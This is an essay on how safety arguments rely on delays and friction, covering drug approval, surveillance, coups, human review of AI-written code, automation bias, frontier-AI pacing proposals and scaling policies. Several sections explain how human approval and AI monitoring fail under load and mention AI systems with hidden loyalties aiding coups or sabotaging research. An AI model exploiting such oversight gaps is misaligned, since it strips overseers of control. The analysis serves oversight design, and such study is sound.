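Merrell could also bypass approval, because the law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for research. It sent about 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, and about 20,000 Americans took the drug. The FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States, some involving tablets bought abroad. In October 1962, Congress gave the FDA more control over such trials and ended automatic approval, so a company had to wait for the agency to approve its drug.

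One famous success can't show that strict approval saves lives overall. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Drug development slowed in other countries too, so the law doesn't explain the whole fall. Still, patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify than children injured by a bad one, so officials may give those patients too little weight.

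### When surveillance became cheap

A passive protection can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), by the legal scholar Harry Surden, describes how this happens to privacy. Lawmakers often did not prohibit a kind of surveillance because most of it was already too difficult or expensive to carry out. Surden calls the resulting protections "structural rights". When technology makes the surveillance easy and cheap, people lose the protection even though the law has not changed.

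In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the government after police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements for 28 days without a valid warrant. The justices gave different reasons. The majority relied on the officers having physically attached something to the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, was more concerned with the four weeks of tracking. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Following a car for a month used to take a large team, which police could justify only for an important investigation.

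In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated how much GPS tracking reduced the cost of following a suspect. Secretly following someone with a team in cars cost about $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker used for 28 days cost about 36 cents an hour. Over those 28 days, the total would be roughly $185,000 by car and $240 by GPS. The police could therefore track more than 700 suspects by GPS for the price of following one by car.

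Courts and legislatures then had to decide whether to replace the lost protection with a rule. California passed a law in 2015 requiring a warrant for phone location data. Members of Congress introduced bills on location tracking from 2011 onwards, but none became law. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before collecting a week or more of a phone's location records.

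A warrant is a conditional delay. The officer has to wait until a judge finds probable cause, even if trackers get cheaper. But the warrant requirement for tracking came years after police had begun using the technology, and government agencies can avoid it by buying similar data from commercial brokers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop this, but the Senate never voted on it.

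Anyone who relies on a task being too expensive or needing too many people should therefore say which rule will replace that barrier when it weakens. For example, if a safety case depends on a fraud needing 200 skilled callers, banks could plan a mandatory check on large transfers and introduce it before software can replace the callers. Waiting until the fraud becomes common would repeat the delay in *Carpenter*.

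### The need for other people's consent

Constitutions impose conditional delays on governments. In 1920, President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, a postmaster in Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the founders had separated powers "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power". He saw friction between the branches as the means of protecting people from autocracy.

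Brandeis lost, which shows a weakness of conditional delays. The law requiring the Senate's consent limited the president only as long as the courts enforced it.

People who seize power also need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, a limit that isn't written into any constitution. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup collapsed within three days after elite troops refused to storm the parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this need for cooperation has long limited seizures of power and AI could remove it. A leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials would have fewer people to persuade. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people trust, or keep the most capable systems for a small group.

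The need for soldiers was never a very reliable protection against coups. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 attempts, of which about half succeeded. Davidson and colleagues' argument is also a forecast, since no army can yet do without people. But it has the same structure as Surden's, because they want rules in place before a passive protection weakens. They propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful ones. A government could also require several officials to approve certain military orders, so that those orders would still need people's consent even if the government no longer needed soldiers' labour.

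### Whether human approval works as a safeguard

AI developers often rely on a similar rule, which requires a person to approve a system's actions before they take effect. This is formally a conditional delay, but it works as one only if the reviewer has enough time to examine each request, judges it independently, and can refuse it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of code review at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go in. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month before the order to 44.3 by the end. The share of changes later reverted did not rise.

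Review changed a great deal.

| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 (baseline) | 3.1 times |
| Number of reviewers | 1 (baseline) | 1.5 times |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that went through without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes roughly tripled, so the number without human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

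The steady revert rate may mean that automated review caught what people used to catch, or that people had been catching little. The rate is good evidence about common mistakes that somebody notices and undoes, but poor evidence about rare, serious ones. If one more change in every 10,000 opened a security hole, the revert rate would rise by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if colleagues found every hole. He and his colleagues also point out that the company was unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on staff use.

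Other evidence suggests the pressure on reviewers is widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 AI organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

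### A review queue that receives too much

Suppose a company lets its AI agents change live systems only after a person approves. The agents send 30 requests a week, and the reviewers can examine 20 properly. The backlog grows by 10 a week. After 26 weeks it holds 260 requests, so a new one waits 13 weeks. With *a* requests and *c* reviews a week, the wait after *t* weeks is

(*a* ÷ *c* − 1) × *t*

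Most companies would change the procedure rather than accept a 13-week wait. The table is based on the assumption that a proper review stops 80% of dangerous requests and a hurried one stops 50%.

| What the company does | Dangerous requests stopped | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews everything properly | 80% | A wait that grows every week |
| Reviews 20 properly, approves 10 unread | 53% | No wait |
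| Hurries through all 30 | 50% | No wait |
| Reviews 20 properly, refuses 10 unread | 87% | A third fail |

The effect of an approval requirement depends heavily on what happens to requests that nobody has read. Under US drug law before 1962, they were approved by default. A company under pressure to ship software has good reason to choose the same default, and it could still truthfully tell a safety reviewer that it has a human approval process.

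Review queues can also become slow before requests exceed capacity, because requests arrive in bursts. In the standard model of random arrivals and review times, the average time to a decision is 1 ÷ (*c* − *a*) weeks, where *c* is the number of reviews that can be done each week and *a* is the average number of requests. If 20 reviews can be done each week, a decision takes half a working day on average with 10 requests a week, but a full week with 19.

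Hiring more reviewers helps until the number of requests doubles again. A more lasting remedy is to reserve human approval for actions that could do serious damage and are hard to reverse. If an automated check can safely clear 15 of the 30 requests, the reviewers have time for the rest. The company then needs evidence about the requests the check clears, because no person will review them.

### Deference to automated advice

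Reviewers with enough time may still accept whatever the machine recommends. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task with student volunteers. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, along with instruments that were always right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, its users noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, users followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the instruments contradicted it.

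Professionals also defer to AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
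| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most cases wrong after a wrong suggestion. This matters for any safety case that multiplies the failure rates of two checks. Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and a person then reviews them all. If the reviewer caught 82% of what the monitor missed, 1.8% of dangerous actions would get through. If the monitor's approval lowered the reviewer's catch rate to 46%, 5.4% would get through, three times as many. These rates come from breast scans and won't carry over to computer code, so a developer has to measure its own.

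An organization can test an approval process by putting known dangerous requests into the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Reviewers may also defer less to the AI if they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, though this takes longer.

A signature alone is weak evidence that someone reviewed a decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, doctors formally made every decision without having time to read the patients' files.

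Reviewers also need the power to refuse. Kelsey had it by law, and her superiors backed her when Merrell complained. At the company He and colleagues studied, management's target counted merged pull requests, so each refusal made the target harder to reach. A safety reviewer should therefore ask how many requests people have refused, whether managers reversed those refusals, and what happened to the people who refused. If nobody has refused a request, the requests may all have been safe, but the company has no evidence yet that its approval process can stop one.

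### Proposals to pace frontier AI

In 2026, people inside the AI industry began to ask for deliberate delays. An open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for mechanisms and doesn't call for a change of pace now. It therefore doesn't slow development by itself, but if governments built the tools in advance, they could respond faster to a later alarm.

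Anthropic's chief executive went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The law would also create two delays. First, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Second, the government could block the training or use of models that reached certain levels of capability without "corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

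According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), OpenAI's leaders made a related proposal the same day for shared limits on capability, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a third approach, a cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay very rapid AI progress by about a year.

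| Proposal | What waits | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| July open letter | Nothing yet | Not applicable |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Amodei's power to block | Training or use of a model | Matching improvements in safety and security |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Moving to the next level of capability | Proof that the safeguards work |
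| Larsen and Dean's cap | Part of the research into more capable AI | A more durable set of rules, if governments agree on one |

Amodei's waiting period ends by default on a set date, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. The 60-day rule Kelsey worked under was similar. She could keep objecting because the law gave her grounds and the company had to answer. Amodei's agency would also need stated grounds for extending the wait and enough staff to use them. A stricter law could end the wait only after the evaluators had reported and the company had dealt with their findings.

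Sixty days may be too short for a thorough assessment. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and most of the groundwork covered a single company. Testing one model is a different job and could go faster, but evaluators would have to be in place before the model was finished.

### Objections to the waiting period

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but expects it to achieve little by itself. In his group's forecasting model, a waiting period that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in AI models would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though this estimate is very uncertain.

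Adding up the waits would give a much larger figure, but it would overstate how much progress slows, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of model before AI reaches a dangerous level. On that assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Häggström was criticising the 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted for itself, which would total only 12 weeks.

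Delays that end only with proof of safety have a different problem. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. A strict requirement for proof would therefore delay such models indefinitely. Westover expects commercial pressure to prevent this by getting weak arguments accepted, so that companies continue "with a stamp of approval". Kelsey could name the studies Merrell had not done. An AI regulator would find it harder to say which missing result should stop a model, and a vague requirement is easier to weaken. Westover also thinks that a company that stops only at the edge of danger may not be able to stop in time.

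David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of small custom models cannot. Where the rules apply to both, a fixed cost does burden smaller companies more. A $20 million assessment would take 0.2% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $10 billion, and 40% at one that brings in $50 million.

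Amodei's proposal, however, applies to frontier companies and models, so most makers of small custom models would not pay those costs. Sacks's accusation is stronger for a company just below the frontier, which would take on the costs just as it began to compete with the leaders. Legislators could reduce this problem by having a public body pay for the assessments, or by charging companies in proportion to their revenue. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine the plan closely, but we can't judge from it whether the delay would reduce the risk.

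Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei's position but wants more control from outside the industry. Writing about Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection is strongest against voluntary promises, because the company that benefits from ending the delay also decides whether to end it. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen observe that there were still no new laws by early December.

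*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. The threat of a lawsuit can make companies careful in advance, and it doesn't delay safe products. But compensation can come years after the harm, as it did when Grünenthal agreed only in 1970 to pay thalidomide victims in West Germany, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports a passage in which Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

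A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Parrack (*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) thinks the United States still has room to slow down, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. The two positions are partly compatible, since a country might have room for a delay of 90 days but not one of ten years.

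Inspectors would also have to check that companies were waiting. A new drug has to appear in pharmacies before a company can profit from it, but an AI company can use a new model for its own research without releasing it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a delay on internal use can't be enforced unless auditors know how the company is using its chips. Otherwise a company could report a 90-day wait while running the new model on unmonitored computers.

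## Writing or rejecting the claim in a safety case, scaling policy or policy debate

Auditors can check a 90-day wait only if they know what is waiting and when the wait began. Claims about delays that nobody imposed need the same detail. For example, a reviewer can't test "Attackers will need at least a year" without knowing which attackers it covers, when the year starts and what will protect people when it ends.

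### The claim form

A claim that relies on friction should have eight entries. The table shows them for an invented safety case, dated 1 January 2027, for a model that could help criminals plan telephone fraud. The developer argues that large-scale fraud also needs about 200 skilled callers, and that gangs take a long time to recruit and train them.

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
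| Harm and date covered | Gangs will not use the model to steal more than $50 million from bank customers by telephone before 1 January 2028 |
| Routes covered | Gangs whose callers are people; the claim leaves out gangs that use software to make the calls |
| Measured delay and its erosion | 18 months at today's pace, or about 12 if the pace of the gangs' work doubles every year |
| Defence being built | Banks will phone customers back before large transfers, starting on 1 September 2027 |
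| Person who watches for change | The developer's head of fraud research, who reports monthly and can suspend the claim |
| Trigger for review | A bank or police force reports a fraud in which software made the calls |
| Expiry date | 1 October 2027 |
| What replaces the friction | The banks' checks or, if those are late, limits on who can use the model |

The claim covers twelve months, but the developer stops relying on it after nine. That leaves three months to restrict access if the banks' checks are late or don't work.

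The trigger should be something the watcher would notice before the harm is widespread. "Losses above $50 million" would be useless here, because by then the harm has happened. The watcher also needs the authority to act, and shouldn't lose a bonus for delaying a release.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains a good model for the entry on defence. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would at least match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, described the report that would be used to determine whether it had succeeded, and stated "moderate confidence". It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October. Anthropic assessed its own work, so an outside check would strengthen the entry, but readers could at least tell whether the defence was late.

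Such entries can also show that a defence will not be ready in time. Anthropic has written that it doubts isolated computer networks are feasible within the next one to two years, which is when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. A claim that named isolated networks as its defence would therefore fail when the delay from friction is compared with the time needed to build them.

A reviewer should reject a claim that doesn't name its routes, because nobody can tell whether the delay affects them. A claim that lacks only the replacement may still be sound about timing, but it can't support a safety claim. A claim with no expiry date or no watcher should go back to its author. A witness at a parliamentary hearing can't recite eight entries, but should be able to give the harm, the date, the routes left out and the rule that would take over.

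### Crediting a delay as a layer of protection

The entries make a claim testable, but a reviewer still has to decide how much it adds to the other protections. Chemical plants and refineries use a method called layer of protection analysis for this. Engineers estimate how often something happens that could start an accident, such as a valve sticking open. They then multiply that frequency by the chance that each protective layer fails. A layer earns credit only if it is:

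- effective, meaning that it can stop the accident by itself and in time
- independent of the event that started the accident and of the other layers
- auditable, meaning that people can test it and record the results

On paper, the Buncefield oil depot in England had two layers of protection against overfilling a petrol tank. Both failed one morning in December 2005. The gauge stuck while the tank was filling, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work because staff had not understood that it needed a padlock to keep it working after a test. The petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people.

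Suppose a dangerous event starts once every ten years on average, and two layers each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, harm occurs 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.

Now suppose that 30% of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables both. Each layer still fails one time in ten, but in 3% of events the shared cause disables both. Each also fails independently in about 7% of events, so the chance that both fail is about 0.03 + 0.07 × 0.07, or 0.035. Harm then occurs about 0.0035 times a year, or once in roughly 290 years.

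If *f* is the number of dangerous events a year, *p* the chance that each layer fails and *β* the share of failures with a common cause, the yearly frequency of harm with two layers is about

*f* × [*β* × *p* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)²]

The table also includes a third layer with the same weakness.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Harm per year, two layers | Harm per year, three layers |
|---|---|---|
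| None | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.0018 | 0.0011 |
| 30% | 0.0035 | 0.0030 |
| 50% | 0.0053 | 0.0050 |

Adding a third safeguard makes harm ten times rarer if all the safeguards fail independently, but only about 13% rarer if 30% of their failures are shared. A developer with several overlapping safeguards may therefore gain more by removing a shared weakness than by adding another.

Better AI can be the shared cause of failure in both layers. Suppose one layer is a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions and the other is novices' lack of laboratory skill. A rival company's new model could help a novice get round the filter and carry out the experiments. If each layer's failure rate rises from 10% to 30%, and the shared portion of failures stays at 30%, harm becomes nearly four times as frequent, at about 0.013 times a year. The shared portion would probably rise too.

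The method suits accidents, such as a valve sticking, better than attacks, because an attacker can look for the weakest layer and try again after failing. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Some friction can pass all three tests. For example, an auditor can send disguised test orders to a DNA supplier and count how many it stops. A shortage of skilled people is harder to credit, because researchers can only estimate it occasionally, and nobody can test it on demand or restore it when it fails. A cautious reviewer would leave it out of the multiplication and treat it as an extra safety margin.

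Technical safeguards can fail an audit too. Mowshowitz notes that after Anthropic found the eleven-month gap in its filters for contractors, it raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The February rating had relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off.

### Criticism of AI safety cases and company frameworks

Safety engineers have complained that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following the methods behind it. Feakins and colleagues point out that developers justify using safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record is no reason for confidence in an AI safety case if the developer leaves out the methods those industries use.

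Feakins and colleagues' main example of a missing method is safety work throughout a system's life. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and firing birds into the finished engine is only one of many checks. Many AI safety cases argue instead that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with the finished version. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can lead to "paper safety", in which a document merely approves a decision the company has already made. They also found a published example that cited test results as direct support for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

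They recommend three tools that would also improve claims about friction. The first is a hazard log, a running list of dangers and what people are doing about each one. The second is a risk owner, a named person who decides whether to accept the risk that remains. The third is the British regulators' standard that this risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an organisation must keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The hazard log is a natural place to keep the claim form, because somebody already has to update the log.

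Feakins and colleagues also discuss Ryan Greenblatt's worry that writing a safety case distracts developers from collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is built from evidence about risk, gathered from the start. That answers him only if developers actually gather that evidence, and a company that starts writing a week before release is likely to neglect this work, as he fears. Feakins and colleagues concede that frontier AI still lacks the agreed standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements, and their worked example is only a basic outline.

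In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticize five AI companies' published frameworks more broadly. They argue that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and promise to respond to each, but don't estimate the danger from what they have missed. The companies also treat a test score as a measure of what a model can do, although it is only a lower bound. None of the five states how much remaining risk would be acceptable.

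Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of the commitments in its March 2025 framework because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. In the same document, it promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. Collman and colleagues think a company can't do both, and that if it doesn't understand a danger, it should estimate that danger with a wide margin of error.

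Part of the charge is out of date, because Anthropic's August 2026 report quantified the risk from new biological weapons and listed weaknesses in its own arguments. But the problem of unlisted dangers remains. The case about misaligned AI in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers eight pathways to harm and includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient". Mowshowitz objects that good answers to eight listed dangers are weak evidence about an unlisted one, since the company prepared its answers for those eight.

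People who rely on friction can overlook dangers too, so the entry on routes should set aside a share of the risk for routes that nobody has thought of. If that share is 10% and a delay removes 90% of the risk from the other routes, at least 19% of the total risk remains.

### Technical arguments expire too

A defender of friction can fairly reply that technical arguments also stop working, since an argument from inability holds only until a model gains the ability. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low. In its August report, it also warned that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

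So a technical claim also needs an expiry date and someone to monitor it. The same form works, with small changes, for the claim that a model is unable to cause harm. The gap between the model's score and the level considered dangerous replaces the measured delay, and the rate at which new prompts, tools and training close that gap replaces erosion.

A developer usually knows when a technical argument needs review. If it tested one version of a model, it can require a new argument before it releases another. It must still allow for users getting more out of the old version, as Buhl and colleagues do by assuming a year of improvements. But friction can disappear without the developer doing anything. A rival might release a better laboratory assistant, or a supplier might drop its background checks to win customers. A claim based on friction therefore needs someone to watch events outside the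 company, and usually needs more frequent review.

### Thresholds based on the speed of progress

Most thresholds in scaling policies concern what a model can do. Models would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but a doubling in the pace of progress can also meet it.

Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a developer that triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, for a ninefold gain. At twice the pace, it would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet the threshold, since twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

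A threshold of this kind can detect a large speed-up while people still do part of the work, so it answers METR's objection that Anthropic's February argument considered only full automation. But test scores improve only after the research behind them is finished, so the warning can come late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document Anthropic filed for investors. On 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that it had already missed one in this way.

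Anthropic's policy reduces this problem by also counting expected progress. On 9 November, the company wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, but it did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The claim form would have required a date and a trigger.

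In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold doesn't cover cases in which AI merely stops progress from slowing down. For example, if new ideas became so much harder to find that progress would halve without AI, and AI kept it at its old pace, the threshold would not be crossed, even though AI had doubled the pace of progress relative to what it would have been. This exclusion is reasonable for a threshold meant to warn of runaway acceleration, but it makes the threshold a poor test of whether people are still the bottleneck, because AI can contribute a great deal without crossing it.

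The policy also lists what Anthropic plans to do by the time it crosses the threshold. The company would carry out ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls these good safeguards but objects that none addresses the central danger, very rapid progress itself. Better logs may reveal that an AI system is sabotaging research, but they don't give anyone more time to respond.

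### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

According to GovAI, Anthropic's earlier policies committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found its capability levels much more ambiguous than it expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed one. A long laboratory trial had not settled that question for biology, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had described its highest security level for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

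The company also argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The original policy had relied on an estimate of how quickly governments would act. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help coordinate the strictest safeguards. But governments moved more slowly than the models improved, and this regulatory lag, meaning slow rule-writing, helped to remove a safeguard.

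Anthropic replaced the pause with narrower promises that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
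| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Mowshowitz points out that the table omits the situation that seems most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safety measures. Mowshowitz also objects that the company decides for itself whether its argument is strong, and that it no longer maintains the ability to pause. Collman and colleagues had noticed that by March 2025 Anthropic had already dropped a promise to arrange its plans and finances so that it could pause.

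*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, replies that the old commitments were less binding than many people thought. Anthropic could always revise them, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The current policy also states that the company would strongly consider pausing in situations the table doesn't cover.

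Anthropic's point about competitors is a serious reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's models are safer without that promise. Any safety case that named the pause as the backup if friction failed needed a different backup after February 2026. A promise that depends on what competitors do also requires someone to track their models and safeguards, which is difficult when companies keep both secret.

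### Five common faults

| Fault | Sign to look for | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a timing claim as a safety claim | The evidence contains "still" or "not yet", but the conclusion is that the system is safe | Ask what protects people after the delay ends |
| Giving no expiry date | The tests have dates but the conclusion doesn't | Set a date, or reject the claim |
| Redefining a threshold when a model approaches it | A company changes the wording shortly before or after a close result | Apply the old and new wording to the same model |
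| Promising fast adoption to investors and slow adoption to regulators | Forecasts for the same product differ by audience | Compare them for the same customers and year |
| Citing existing regulation as a reason to remove regulation | The delay comes from a rule that the speaker wants to repeal | Measure the delay again as if the rule had gone |

A changed threshold isn't always a sign of bad faith. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026 and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. The July change took effect one week before the date its next risk report covered, and METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by then. But Anthropic published each change, explained that the research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", and four months later declared that it had been met.

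Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But Mowshowitz wants them to meet a much higher standard before they change a rule in response to an event that the rule is about to cover. A company could show that it meets the standard by reporting its results under both the old and new wording for at least a year. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, readers can judge whether the difference matters.

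A company is at fault if it gives different audiences conflicting forecasts about the same customers. Its forecasts can honestly differ when they cover different customers, since it may expect banks to adopt its product within a year and hospitals to take ten. A reviewer can check for this fault by comparing the company's investor filings with its submissions to government. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that tells investors this can't credibly tell a regulator that human researchers will keep progress slow for years. Anthropic's filings alone don't show this fault, since the company used them to disclose that it had met its threshold.

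The last fault in the table is easy to miss because the argument's premise is often true. Suppose a trade association argues that AI diagnosis is low-risk because each product waits months for approval, and then asks legislators to exempt it from approval. The wait exists only because of the rule the association wants to remove.

The US Supreme Court divided over a similar argument in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013). Under the Voting Rights Act, some states and counties with a history of discrimination needed federal approval before they changed their voting rules. The majority struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval, partly because voting conditions there had improved so much. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, compared ending the approvals to "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet." Her comparison holds only if the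 approvals were preventing discrimination, so someone who wants to keep a rule must also show that it prevents the harm.

### Rewriting arguments A, B and C

Argument A was "People still direct AI research, so the risk from automated research is low." Its first half is still true of Anthropic, the company with the best public evidence. Its second half doesn't follow, because METR found that progress there had probably doubled while people were still in charge. The argument also has no expiry date, and names nothing that would take over once people stop being essential. The evidence supports only this:

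> In October 2026, people at Anthropic still did the most important research themselves, but the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. This claim applies only to Anthropic, and only until the company starts using a more capable model in its research.

A developer may still be able to show that the risk is low, as METR agreed it was for Anthropic's July models, but the argument has to be based on what the models can do and how well the developer controls them.

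Argument B, "A novice with a chatbot still lacks laboratory skill," has better evidence behind it, because researchers tested it in a randomised trial. The rewritten claim keeps to what the trial covered:

> Most people without laboratory training will fail at the core tasks of making a virus if they have eight weeks to learn and use AI models no better than those of mid-2025. This claim doesn't cover trained people, organised groups, states or newer models.

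A developer that releases a better model in December 2026 should therefore not count the need for laboratory skill when it multiplies the layers of protection together. It should rely on filters and DNA screening that auditors can test. The trial is still useful as evidence of an extra safety margin.

Argument C was "Adoption takes decades, so new rules can wait." It doesn't include a specific harm, so a reviewer has to supply one, such as job losses that would begin once AI assists half of all working hours. In the United States, AI assisted 6.3% of working hours in spring 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024. The projected date for reaching half depends mainly on how one extends that trend.

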